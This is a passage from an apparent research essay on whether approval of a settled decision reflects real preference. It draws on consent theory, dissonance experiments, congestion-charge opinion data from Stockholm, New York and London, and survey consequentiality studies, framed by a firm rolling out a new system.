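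0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4) ≈ 0.64

Now suppose that calling the dam certain raises those chances to 80% and 70%. The same approval should then make the observer only 53% confident that the dam is good, because 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53. Residents are more likely to approve, but each approval is weaker evidence. Asking the whole town would help only if the observer knew how much people had adapted. Otherwise, 700 approvals out of 1,000 could mean that residents had freely judged a good dam or had become resigned to a bad one.

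The shopkeeper's approval is still good evidence that the dam is a good idea, because the flood records persuaded her. The teacher's approval shows that someone determined to enjoy the lake can do so, which is worth knowing but falls well short of showing that the dam is a good idea. The tenant's approval is evidence only about the flat and the cash. Elster and Colburn ask useful questions here, because how people came to approve affects what anyone can infer from their approval.

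Giving permission, by contrast, makes it acceptable for another person to do what would otherwise wrong you. On Enoch's account, people have this power because it matters that they control their own lives. They don't need good reasons for using it. If the town held a binding vote and the farmer voted for the dam because he likes herons, his vote would still give permission, even though it would be poor evidence about the dam. The shopkeeper has excellent reasons for approving of the dam, but her approval doesn't give permission because she could not have refused it.

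Enoch argues that adaptation alone doesn't invalidate consent. If a music lover realizes she has too little talent to compose, comes to prefer philosophy, and gives away her instruments, the person who takes them isn't stealing. But if she gave up music because someone lied to her about her talent, her consent may lack its full force. Similarly, Enoch argues that if the fox in Aesop's fable had a right to the grapes and could reach them until Aesop took them away for the sake of the story, the fox's new preference for going without would not be fully his own.

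The skipped hearing puts the farmer in much the same position as this second fox. He might feel exactly the same about the lake if the authority had held a fair hearing and then decided to build, but Enoch thinks the farmer's approval counts for less as permission only when the authority has wronged him. Enoch treats this as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it influenced the preference, and he denies that it gives outsiders a reason to override the person's choices. The farmer could later make the preference his own, perhaps by understanding how it arose and still endorsing it. He still would not have permitted the dam when the authority built it, just as a patient who is glad of an operation did not consent to it if the surgeon never asked.

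Enoch adds that people consent to one thing rather than another. The tenant has agreed to a flat rather than cash, but that doesn't cover the decision that left him with only those two options. The authority can still get real permission for whatever it has left open, such as where to put the new school or whether to move the graves from the churchyard, though residents who agree to these things have not thereby agreed to the flood.

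## Whether minds change, people learn, or the measurement misleads

A survey a year after the dam announcement would count the farmer and the shopkeeper the same way, although she had learned something about the dam and he had merely adapted to it. The way researchers measure approval can also make it seem to rise when nobody has changed their mind. Psychologists have tried to separate these possibilities with experiments on gifts and essays, and economists have studied what happened to opinion when cities began charging people to drive. None of this work concerns AI, but anyone who compares approval before and after an AI system launches faces the same problem.

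### Gifts and vegetables

The laboratory research began with the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which the psychologist Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s. It holds that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and change some of them to relieve the discomfort. In 1956 Jack Brehm, who later proposed the theory of reactance, tested the idea by asking women students to rate eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio. He then let each student choose one of two products to keep as a gift, and asked her to rate all eight again. The second time, students rated the product they had chosen higher and the one they had turned down lower, especially if their first ratings of the two had been close. According to Festinger's theory, a student who takes the toaster is bothered by having given up a good radio, so she dwells on the toaster's merits and the radio's faults.

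Brehm's 1959 experiment came closer to a fait accompli, a term he used in the paper's title. He persuaded schoolchildren to eat a vegetable they disliked in return for a small reward. While they were eating, he told some of them that he would tell their parents what they had eaten, which suggested that they would get more of it at home. These children came to like the vegetable more than the others did. They had agreed to eat it before they knew their parents would be told, so they were stuck with a consequence they had not chosen. But a child who expects his parents to hear that he ate a vegetable may also be reluctant to tell the experimenter that he hates it.

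### How a preference can seem to change

Psychologists repeated the gift experiment in many forms over the next fifty years and found the same pattern. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this pattern would appear even if nobody's liking had changed. People's ratings of how much they like something are partly random, so a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed.

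Suppose a student's true liking is 5.4 for the toaster and 4.6 for the radio, but by chance she first rates both at 5. She picks the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, chance is as likely to push her ratings up as down, so on average they match her true liking.

| Product | True liking | First rating | Average second rating | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster (chosen) | 5.4 | 5 | 5.4 | +0.4 |
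| Radio (rejected) | 4.6 | 5 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

Researchers add the chosen product's rise to the rejected product's fall and call the total the spread. Here it is 0.8, although the student likes both products as much as she did at the start. If she chose less reliably, taking the toaster only three times out of four, the average spread would shrink to 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

One way to measure the error is to have a second group rate the products twice before choosing. Their choice comes after both ratings, so it can't cause a spread between them, yet Chen and Risen still found one. Subtracting this spread from the one in the usual experiment leaves the effect of choosing. A later paper, *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, disproves the general form of Chen and Risen's mathematical result by showing that the error can run in the opposite direction. It still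 rejects the original design, because that design can make people's preferences appear to change when they haven't.

Another solution is to mislead people about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, in which people pick one of two faces and the researcher then shows them the other as if they had picked it. Participants were later more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and they rated it as more attractive. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain this, because the participants' first choices suggested that they preferred the face they had picked.

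Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), combined the experiments that avoid the error and found that choosing does change preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. The effect is modest, but it holds up against the objection even though much of the original evidence for it does not.

Chen and Risen's objection also doesn't apply to some of the research on settled outcomes. The error arises when researchers sort options by what people chose, so it can't explain a difference between groups that researchers formed at random. The Stanford students who read about tuition rises didn't choose anything. In Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment everyone chose, so chance should have produced the same spread whether or not students could exchange their poster. Brehm's vegetable experiment avoids the error for a similar reason, because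 all the children ate the vegetable and only some heard about the letter.

A firm could easily mistake an imprecise rating for a change of mind, though. Suppose staff give two versions of the database plan the same average rating, then vote for one of them and rate both again a month later. If the winning version gains half a point, the firm may think its staff came to like it more after the vote, when they had slightly preferred it all along and the first ratings didn't show it.

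### Essays in favour of higher fees

Festinger's theory also predicts that people who argue against their own views will start to believe what they have argued, especially if they could have refused, because they can't tell themselves that they had no choice. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students write in favour of banning alcohol on campus, and found that attitudes changed more among those who felt free to decline.

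According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories in 19 countries repeated the experiment with nearly 4,900 participants. Most laboratories used a proposed tuition increase as the topic. Researchers told some students to write an essay supporting the increase and let others choose whether to write one. A control group suggested other topics for the university to consider. Students who wrote in favour of the increase were less opposed to it afterwards than the control group, but those who had a choice changed no more than those who did not.

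The result is good evidence because the study was much larger than earlier ones. Croyle and Cooper had 10 people in each group, so they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, a huge shift in attitude. The replication analysed about 1,270 people per group and could have detected a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations.

In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), the replication team answers several critics. Students given a choice reported feeling freer than students under orders, so the instructions had worked in that respect. But Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that students under orders still rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may have experienced dissonance too, in which case both groups would have changed their attitudes for the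 same reason. Other critics suggested that modern consent forms, which stress that taking part is voluntary, make it hard for anyone in an experiment to feel coerced.

Sleegers and colleagues reply that nine earlier studies reported even more freedom in their low-choice groups and still claimed to support the theory. This reply is weak because it relies on the same small studies whose reliability the team doubts. The more important question is how freedom affects attitudes. If attitudes change a little more with each increase in freedom, a study this large should have detected even a small difference between the groups. But if people escape dissonance only when they feel they had no choice at all, the experiment lacked the comparison it needed. Sleegers and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have not settled which is true.

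The critics also reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote in favour of the increase, those who felt freer had changed their attitudes more. Sleegers and colleagues note that this is only a correlation. Students with strong views may have felt less free to write the essay and also been harder to persuade. The correlation was reversed in the control group, which dissonance theory doesn't obviously explain.

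The replication therefore gives little reason to think that a reviewer who approves a plan voluntarily will come to like it more than one who approves under orders. It does not refute rationalization, since people who are stuck with an outcome usually had no choice about it. The change that did appear may be learning. A student who must think of reasons for higher fees might remember that her laboratory needs new equipment, and find that reason convincing. Similarly, if a firm makes reviewers write a justification each time they approve something, the writing might raise their opinion of the plan.

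### Stockholm's road charge

Outside the laboratory, the best records of people changing their minds about an imposed policy come from cities that charge drivers to enter the centre. Support for these charges often falls before they start and recovers afterwards, a pattern that Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday’s Headlines* (2025) calls the "Valley of Political Death".

Stockholm introduced its congestion charge in January 2006 as a trial, after the mayor had promised not to. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

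| Survey | Status of the charge | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Trial about to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Trial under way | 53% |
| December 2007 | Permanent, after a referendum | 65% |
| 2010 | Permanent | 67% |
| 2011 | Permanent | 68% |

Support for the charge fell before the trial, whereas the McGuires would expect people to support a charge more as it becomes more likely. But the drop came during a bitter public argument about the mayor's broken promise, when 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% were positive.

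The rise in 2006 is hard to explain on Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons's account. Stockholm's charge was a temporary experiment that voters would soon have a chance to reject, so on their account people should have resisted it, but support rose by 19 points within months of the start. The city switched the charge off before the September referendum, and 53% of voters chose to bring it back.

Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects had changed too little to account for the increase in support, although learning seems a more natural explanation of that first rise. Traffic into the centre fell by about 22%, and queues shrank by 30–50%. But by 2010 and 2011, about as many people believed in the benefits as in 2004, while support was about 25 points higher. Support had more than tripled even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion.

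That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each survey drew a new sample. The people who saw no effect in 2011 were not the same people who expected none in 2005. Some supporters had probably forgotten what the traffic used to be like and joined the "no effect" group, which would raise that group's support without anyone changing their view of the charge. The overall figures, which don't have this weakness, suggest that something other than believing traffic had fallen kept support high. People may also have learned that the charge disrupted their lives less than they had feared. Eliasson thinks such learning could explain some of the change but not its size, because support rose by similar amounts among people who paid often and people who never paid.

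He favours another explanation, that the meaning of the charge changed. During the trial, politicians fought over it as a moral question about the environment and the freedom to drive. After the referendum, a centre-right government that had opposed the charge brought it back and set aside its revenue for a new road, and the charge became a technical matter that aroused little feeling. If so, some people who said yes in 2007 were judging a different policy from the one they had rejected in 2005.

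People also reported their own changes of mind unreliably. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge. When a survey asked about the same period a year later, only 13% said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. They had been just as unaware of changes in their driving, and seem not to have noticed about three-quarters of the drop in their car trips. Asking approvers whether they have adapted, as Colburn's account of adaptive preferences might suggest, would probably miss many who have.

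### The pull of the status quo

Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed residents by post before and after, and tried to separate the possible causes of the change in their attitudes. They attribute most of it to *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place, and none of it to benefits being larger than people expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reach a similar conclusion from four cities, where people's underlying attitudes were much alike.

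Status quo bias is a pattern with more than one possible cause. Rationalization could produce it, but so could loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Suppose a charge would cost a driver $2 a day and save her time worth $1.50 to her, and that losses count double for her. Before the charge starts, she compares a gain of $1.50 with a loss that feels like $4, so she opposes it. A year later, abolishing it would give her back $2 but take away time whose loss feels like $3, so she opposes abolition. Her answer has changed because she is comparing from a different starting point, even though she has neither learned anything nor rationalized the charge.

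Status quo bias can also reduce support for a charge that people have accepted. ITF's *Swedish congestion charges long term effects* reports that support in Sweden declined after officials revised the charges. Status quo bias predicts this decline because the revision was a new change to resist, but drivers may also have disliked the new terms.

When people's belief that a congestion charge works grows along with their support for it, the support may be partly causing the belief. In KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, Maria Börjesson, who worked on the Gothenburg study, describes a "feedback loop" in which each strengthens the other. Someone may start to notice clear roads because they have accepted the charge. To show that people learned, researchers therefore need to change what people know and see whether support follows.

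### New York's toll

Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, did this in New York, which in January 2025 began charging most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. She surveyed residents of the city's metropolitan area and of upstate New York in October 2024 and again in February 2025, about a month after the toll started. Many people answered both surveys.

| Response | Before the toll | After it started |
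|---|---|---|
| Support | 38% | 41% |
| Oppose | 41% | 33% |
| Neutral or unsure | 21% | 26% |
| Had heard nothing about the toll | 22% | 10% |
| Knew the amount of the toll | 35% | 53% |

The three-point rise in support is about the size of the sampling error in one such survey, although Yang finds it statistically significant after adjusting for respondents' characteristics. The fall in opposition is clearer, and much of it went to the neutral group, so the toll seems to have moved more opponents to neutrality than to support.

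Yang thinks that greater knowledge explains at least part of the change. People did have a benefit to learn about, since *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* estimates that the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11%. But her own figures don't entirely fit this explanation, because people who were very familiar with the toll were far less likely to be neutral than people who had never heard of it. If growing familiarity had been the main cause, the neutral group should have shrunk, but it grew.

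Her experiment gives stronger evidence. In the February survey, she showed some respondents a chart of a route from New Jersey into Manhattan, where the drive had shortened from 18 minutes to 13. Others saw a chart of a route outside the zone, where the drive had lengthened from 30 minutes to 34. A control group saw neither. Seeing the faster route raised support by 9 percentage points among people who had not supported the toll, while seeing the slower one lowered it by about 14 points among those who had. Hardly anyone in the survey could have used either route to get to work, so they were responding to the toll's effects on others. Commuters whose own journeys had become faster noticed but were no more likely to support the toll than anyone else.

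People who had only rationalized the toll should have been reluctant to accept the bad news. Instead, some supporters dropped their support after seeing one unfavourable number, which suggests that their opinion rested partly on what they thought the toll achieved. Yang adds that the good news had the most effect on people who had underestimated the improvement, as expected if they were learning. However, the difference between them and people who had guessed too optimistically could easily be due to chance. All respondents also gave their second opinion minutes after seeing the chart, when some may have guessed the answer the researcher expected.

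The experiment shows that information can change minds about the toll, but not that it did so between October and February, when the toll's prospects and politics also changed. Governor Kathy Hochul had paused the plan indefinitely in June 2024, so in October people were judging a toll that might never come. She revived it in November and cut it from $15 to $9. In February the Trump administration ordered an end to the toll, which made it a partisan issue. Empire Report New York's *The Politics of Congestion Pricing Have Changed* suggests that this helped the governor in a state where Trump is unpopular, and cites a poll in which voters backed her fight with Washington by 46% to 36%. Some Democrats may have come to support the toll because Trump opposed it, without learning how it worked or resigning themselves to it.

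The pause could in principle show what happens when a policy stops looking certain. If New Yorkers had begun to accept the toll because it was coming, support should have dropped once it seemed dead. Yang's main comparison starts in October, so it leaves out any effect the pause had on opinion. Siena College polls give a rough picture. Streetsblog NYC's *Friday’s Headlines Ask, ‘Was It Worth It, Governor?’* (2024) reports that 45% of New Yorkers supported the pause soon after it happened and 23% opposed it. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday’s Headlines* (2024) reports that by August, 59% of voters wanted Hochul to stop the toll permanently. The polls asked different questions, so these figures don't establish that opposition to the toll grew. The pause had also already happened when pollsters asked about it, so the 45% may include people who were simply going along with the governor's decision.

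Siena also recorded a larger change than Yang did after the toll began. Support in its polls rose from 29% in December 2024 to, according to Streetsblog NYC, 39% the following May, when 41% still opposed the toll. In December the toll was no longer an abandoned plan and had a launch date again, so these polls come closer to comparing an announced policy with one in force, as Laurin did with Trump's inauguration.

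### Why London changed more

Opinion shifted much more in London. Yang reports that about 40% of Londoners supported the congestion charge before it began in February 2003, and 57% did a month later. The share who thought it would reduce traffic, or was already reducing it, rose from about half to more than 70%.

Learning and rationalization would each explain the difference between the two cities. Learning would explain it because average speeds in central London rose by 28%, far more than in Manhattan, so Londoners had more to be pleased about. They also came to like their charge more even though it was more expensive, at £5, or about $14 in 2025 money. Rationalization would explain it because Londoners had better reason to think that they were stuck with the charge. London's mayor imposed it on his own authority, whereas New Yorkers had watched their governor cancel the toll and bring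 it back, and they answered the last survey in the month when the federal government tried to abolish it.

The transport authority no longer has the survey data, so nobody can check which Londoners changed their minds or whether they were the ones who noticed faster traffic. Yang's research on the period before the charge suggests that people misjudged it. Support was lower in areas where her model predicted larger benefits. She suggests that drivers who meant to keep driving assumed others would too, and so expected little relief from traffic. People with mistaken expectations have more to learn from experience, but they may also rationalize the outcome.

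### A test that could tell them apart

Learning and rationalization would both raise support for a policy that takes effect, works and looks permanent, as most surviving road charges do. To tell them apart, researchers would need to vary how well a policy works independently of how permanent it looks.

| What people experience | If they learn | If they rationalize |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic improves, charge is permanent | Support rises | Support rises |
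| Traffic improves, charge may soon end | Support rises | Little change |
| Traffic doesn't improve, charge is permanent | No change, or support falls | Support rises |
| Traffic doesn't improve, charge may soon end | No change, or support falls | Little change |

Stockholm's 2006 trial resembles the second case, and the rise in support at that time favours learning as the explanation. In later years, support stayed high as belief in the benefits faded, which resembles the third case in one respect and favours rationalization or loss aversion. But these are interpretations of one city's history, and the newspapers, the parties and the use of the money also changed.

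Experimenters have so far varied one factor at a time. Yang changed what people knew about traffic while the toll's status stayed the same. Schade and Baum (2007), in *Reactance or acceptance?*, instead varied how likely a motorway toll appeared to 140 German car drivers. Drivers who were convinced that the toll was coming viewed it more favourably than those who were less convinced. No toll existed yet, so they could not have learned from using it, but like the students in the speed-limit experiment, they might have taken certainty as a sign of merit. If Schade and Baum grouped drivers by what they believed rather than by what they had read, the result could also arise because people who liked the idea of a toll were readier to believe it was coming. Together, the two experiments suggest that both processes are real but don't show which is larger.

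A bigger study of New York may help. Carattini, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The New York congestion charge*, planned to survey 12,000 people in December 2024 and again six months later. A third live in the New York area, and the rest live in four American metropolitan areas without a charge or in London and Singapore, which already have one. These comparison groups should reveal any change in opinion not caused by living under the toll. An earlier study by Carattini and others used the same approach when a government began charging for rubbish by the bag, and found that support rose where the charge was new but not where people already had one.

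In the New York study, a random half of the respondents also read beforehand that such charges had cut traffic by 20–30% in other cities. If people change their minds because they learn that a charge works, those who already know should change less when it starts. If they are rationalizing, the information should have little effect on how much their views change. No results seem to have appeared yet. The design doesn't vary how permanent the charge looks, so researchers could still confuse rationalization with loss aversion.

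A firm can test these explanations more easily than a city can, because it can install an AI system in some departments before others. Suppose it truthfully tells all its staff that a new database system is permanent, then moves a randomly chosen half of its departments in March and the rest in June. In April everyone knows the system is permanent, but only half the departments have used it. If approval has risen equally in both halves since before the announcement, using the system can't be the reason. If it has risen only in the departments that have moved, staff there may have learned that the system works, but they may also be rationalizing something that now feels real, as Laurin would expect. The firm could help separate these two explanations by looking at departments where the move went badly and records disappeared. If approval rose there too, staff probably didn't learn to like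 the system from how it performed.

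## What a question measures when the answer cannot matter

If the firm moved half its departments first and then asked staff about the new system, it might still learn little, because people who believe the system is permanent have no practical reason to answer carefully. Economists have long faced this problem in surveys that ask what people would pay for things that aren't sold, such as cleaner rivers. Governments use these surveys to judge whether a project is worth its cost. Critics doubted that anyone would answer hypothetical questions accurately. The research that followed isn't about AI, but it explains fairly precisely when approval is likely to reflect what people want.

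### When an answer could change something

In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, which explains and extends their 2007 theory, Carson and Groves (2011) think questions should be classified by whether they are consequential rather than by whether they are real or hypothetical. A question is inconsequential if the respondent believes her answer has no chance of influencing the decision, or if she doesn't care how the decision turns out. Every answer then leaves her equally well off, so economic theory can't predict which one she will give. She may choose an answer out of politeness, because it takes less effort, or for the satisfaction of speaking her mind.

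In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) express the benefit of voting one way instead of the other as the change in the probability that the project goes ahead, multiplied by how much better or worse off the project would leave the voter. Suppose the database move would leave an employee 100 points worse off, and her objection would lower the chance of the move from 60% to 58%. Objecting is then worth 2 points to her. If the firm will go ahead whatever she says, objecting is worth nothing, even if the move would leave her 10,000 points worse off.

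Even a binding vote can be inconsequential to someone who is certain that a majority of her colleagues have already made up their minds. Whether it is inconsequential to her depends on how much influence she believes she has, even if she is wrong.

People may answer dishonestly even when they believe their answer matters. Vossler and colleagues list further conditions that together make answering honestly the best strategy. People must vote yes or no on a single project, the authority must be able to make them pay their share, and a yes vote must never make the project less likely. If the firm instead offered staff a choice between the old database, a good new one and a cheap new one, someone who wanted the good one might vote for the old one to keep the cheap one from winning. Carson and Groves also expect people to overstate their interest in a new product, since saying yes may bring it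 to market and they can decide later whether to buy it.

### The cost of objecting

If approving and objecting take the same effort, even a tiny chance of influence gives an opponent of the move a reason to object. In practice objecting usually costs more, because she has to write a comment, attend a meeting or annoy her manager. She gains by objecting only if

p × L > c

where p is the amount by which her objection lowers the chance of the move, L is the loss she would avoid if the move were cancelled, and c is the extra cost of objecting. (This p is unrelated to the p-values in earlier sections.) With L = 100 and c = 5, objecting pays only if p is greater than 0.05.

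Announcing a date lowers p without changing L, so it can stop people from objecting even if they dislike the move just as much. Those who would lose the least from the move stop first. Suppose 60 of the firm's 100 staff oppose the move. They fall into three groups of 20, with a different loss per person in each group, and objecting would take 5 points from each person who did it.

| Loss from the move | Smallest p at which objecting pays | If p = 0.30 | If p = 0.05 | If p = 0.01 |
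|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.25 | Object | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| 60 points | 0.083 | Object | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| 200 points | 0.025 | Object | Object | Stay silent |

The firm would hear 60 objections, 20 or none depending on the case, although the same 60 people oppose the move each time. Opponents can stay silent without having developed learned helplessness.

In this calculation, the firm can also get more objections without giving staff more influence, unless p is zero. If it replaced the signed comment with an anonymous click, reducing c from 5 points to 0.2, all 60 opponents would have a reason to object even if p were only 0.02.

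### People who object anyway

Many people object to things they can't stop, some because they think approving would be dishonest and some because they want their disagreement on record. If speaking out is worth v points to an employee whatever happens next, she will object when p × L + v is greater than c. When p is zero, her answer depends only on how much she values speaking her mind (v) and how much she dislikes the trouble it causes (c). It may still partly reflect how much she would lose from the move, because people who stand to lose more probably also get more satisfaction from objecting. But a blunt employee who mildly dislikes the move may object while a tactful one who dreads it approves.

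Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, propose detecting motives unrelated to consequences by varying the probability that a person's choice will take effect. If someone cares only about consequences, and neither option takes more effort or money to choose, lowering that probability shouldn't change her choice, because it makes the consequences of both options less likely to the same degree. If her choice does change, something other than the consequences must have influenced it. A firm could apply this by truthfully telling staff that it will act on a random 50%, 10% or 1% of individual requests to keep the old system, and comparing how many people make a request at each percentage.

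People's habit of answering honestly also limits the theory. In defence of surveys, Carson and Groves point out that polls taken shortly before elections predict the results well. Someone who answers a poll has almost no influence on the election, so the accuracy of polls suggests that many people report what they want even when they gain nothing by it, at least when the answer is short and the pollster is a stranger. Answering honestly is more awkward for an employee whose manager asks about the manager's own project.

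Carson and Groves also think inconsequential questions are rare outside laboratories, because hardly anyone would pay for a survey and then ignore it. That seems too optimistic for plans that are already settled. An organization may ask for views because a rule requires it, or so that it can say it did. Asking also costs almost nothing when the question is one more box on a screen.

### Paying for trees in Quebec

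Vossler and colleagues tested how much influence people need to feel they have before their answers resemble binding decisions. They recruited 220 people in Quebec City, mostly through a university's mailing lists, and asked each to vote on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees along streams or roads in farmland. Each proposal would cost the voter C$10, C$25, C$50 or C$75.

For three of the four groups, the votes could lead to real planting and real payments. For one group, the researchers rolled a die to pick a proposal, then carried it out with a probability equal to its share of yes votes. If 60% had voted yes, there was a 60% chance that everyone would pay and the trees would be planted. For a second group, the researchers used a mathematically equivalent method, drawing coloured chips from a bag. A third group knew that votes would decide the matter but not how. After three of the six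 sessions with real payments, the researchers planted trees, one kilometre each time.

People in the fourth group voted on the same proposals, but their votes could not lead to any planting or payment. The researchers told every group that a government agency would receive the results, and they told the fourth group only that.

For a typical project of three rows of trees along 600 metres of road, people in the simplest binding group were willing to pay an average of C$45.05. Those in the group without payments stated an average of C$59.63, or 32% more. The three groups that could have to pay did not differ detectably, so people seem not to have needed to know the exact voting rule.

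After voting, participants rated how far the authorities would take their choices into account, from "not at all" to "very strongly". In the group without payments, 30 of 55 chose "moderately" or higher. When Vossler and colleagues analyzed only these 30, the values they stated no longer differed significantly from those in the binding groups. Believing that their answers would have moderate influence, even if not a decisive one, was apparently enough.

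The result is less certain than it sounds. With only 30 people left, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who would feel influential, so the 30 may have differed from the other 25 in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Only one person in the group without payments answered "not at all", so hardly anyone in the experiment felt completely powerless. The experiment therefore compares weak influence with moderate influence and provides little evidence about people who feel they have none.

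Carson, Groves and List (2014), in *Consequentiality*, ran a field experiment in which people voted on whether to provide a public good, and the results fitted the theory. According to Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring consequentiality*, that work supports a "knife-edge" rule, under which the share of people voting yes doesn't depend on how likely the vote is to count, as long as the chance is above zero. The Quebec result suggests that the chance has to be rather higher than that. One possible reason is that people who expect to have very little influence may not think it worth the effort to compare 12 proposals carefully. Another is that people who answered "weakly" may have meant "not really".

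The extra 32% resembles approval inflation in that people who felt less influential placed a higher value on the trees. But they could support the planting without paying for it, whereas staff who approve a settled database move will have to live with it. In both cases, people's answers don't change the burden the project places on them, so that burden gives them little reason to say no.

### Why believers in a survey often favour the policy

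Mohr and colleagues list several environmental surveys in which people who thought their answers would count were more likely to support the proposal. This is the opposite of what we would expect if feeling powerless made people approve. Other surveys found no link between support and believing that one's answers would count.

In their own survey, Mohr and colleagues asked 737 residents of the Appalachian region about a plan to reduce the heat and salt that stormwater carries into streams, in return for a one-time tax. The average amount people were willing to pay was clearly positive among those who regarded the survey as consequential and indistinguishable from zero among those who did not. This held however strictly the researchers drew the line between the two groups.

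These results count against the idea that powerlessness simply inflates approval. Mohr and colleagues note that the theory doesn't predict which way people will lean when their answer has no consequences. Respondents may say yes to be agreeable, or give a "protest no" because they resent the question or distrust the asker. In the database example, one employee might approve the move because objecting would only spoil the mood, while another might reject it because saying no can't do any harm.

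The cause of the link is hard to determine, however. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, point out that people's belief in their influence often depends on their preferences. Someone who wants cleaner streams may hope the survey will help bring them about, much as voters in 1980 tended to expect their own candidate to win. Trust could also produce the link. Mohr and colleagues found that people with more confidence in their local government were more likely to think the survey would influence policy, and such people may also be more willing to give that government money.

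How the researchers counted answers may also have contributed. Mohr and colleagues counted undecided respondents as voting no, which is cautious when estimating how much a community would pay. But people who think a survey is pointless may be less inclined to make up their minds, and this rule would then count them as opponents.

These surveys' results are also hard to apply to a settled plan, because people who think their answers have no influence may expect different outcomes. A resident who thinks a stormwater survey won't influence anyone probably expects the government to leave the streams as they are, while an employee who thinks her opinion of the database won't influence anyone expects the firm to go ahead. If people tend to side with whatever they expect, the resident would lean towards no and the employee towards yes. The surveys can't test this because they asked whether answers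 could affect policy, not what would happen if they had no effect.

Experiments that change what people believe give better evidence than correlations. Mohr and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kabaya in which support rose when the text stressed the survey's relevance to policy and fell when it stressed that people would have to pay. An organization may therefore get different results depending on whether it tells people that their answers count or that they will have to pay, even if both statements are true.

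A more useful sign that answers are inconsequential may be that they don't change with the facts. Mohr and colleagues report that in a 2014 study by Interis and Petrolia, people who thought the survey didn't matter were less sensitive to how much the proposed policy would achieve. The firm could test for this by describing two versions of the move to different staff, one that would halve the time each search takes and one that would save a few seconds a day. If approval is the same for both, the answers are probably a poor measure of either version's merits.

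### Rewarding honesty about something that won't happen

Zawojska and Krawczyk tried to give people a reason to answer honestly without promising them any influence. They used choice-matching, a method that Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, in a survey of 195 Warsaw residents aged up to 40. The main question was hypothetical and asked how much extra tax people would pay each year for five years to put solar panels in public places such as stations and parks.

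Before that, everyone decided how to split 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers would carry out this split for three people chosen at random. In the choice-matching group, they would also draw three more people and split the money according to the average choice of others who had answered similarly about the solar panels.

The researchers meant this second draw to reward honesty. Suppose a man cares little about the environment and wants to keep most of the 1,000 zloty. If he claims he would pay a high tax for solar panels, the researchers will match him with keen environmentalists, and their average choice may send most of his money to the forest. He does better by admitting that he wouldn't pay much.

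People in the choice-matching group said they would pay an average of 300 zloty a year, compared with 198 in an ordinary version of the survey. The medians were much closer, at 120 and 100 zloty. If the higher figures are more accurate, people in the ordinary survey understated how much they valued the panels, the reverse of what happened in Quebec. Zawojska and Krawczyk acknowledge that nobody knows the true values, so they can't check directly which figures are closer.

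The method works only if people who value solar panels more also tend to give more to forests, and if respondents expect this. The correlation between the two amounts was 0.15. When the researchers later asked 166 other people to guess the relationship, only about half expected it to be positive, and more than a quarter expected it to be negative.

The weak correlation suggests another reason for the higher figures. On average, people gave more than two-thirds of the 1,000 zloty to the forest. Someone who loves forests but is indifferent to solar panels would want the researchers to match her with generous donors. If she expected those donors to favour solar power too, she could get such a match by exaggerating how much she would pay for panels, so the method would reward her for giving a false answer.

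If researchers can find a better pair of questions, choice-matching might help a firm learn what its staff think of a move it won't reconsider, without having to pretend that the decision is still open. Even honest approval would only be evidence, though, and wouldn't give the firm permission for the move.

Giving people more influence may not always show more clearly what each of them wants, either. Zawojska and Krawczyk describe recent research suggesting that people who think their answers matter may feel responsible for the effects on others, such as making everyone pay a tax, and set aside their own preferences. An engineer who could cancel the database move might approve it for her colleagues' sake even though she would rather keep the old system. This is a problem only if the firm wants to know what she would like for herself rather than what she thinks the firm should do.

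### Speaking after the decision

Consulting people can change how they feel about a decision even when it can't change the decision. In an experiment by the psychologists Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), 179 students were to work on a task with a performance goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others only once it was fixed, and the rest not at all.

Students rated the procedure fairest if they had spoken before the decision and least fair if they had not been able to speak at all. Those who spoke after the decision, when it was too late to affect the goal, gave ratings in between. Lind and colleagues concluded that people value a say partly because it might get them what they want and partly for its own sake, perhaps because being heard is a sign of respect.

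It is hard to rule out entirely that even a student who knew the goal was fixed still hoped a good argument could reopen it. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, argue that having a say makes people think they will get what they want.

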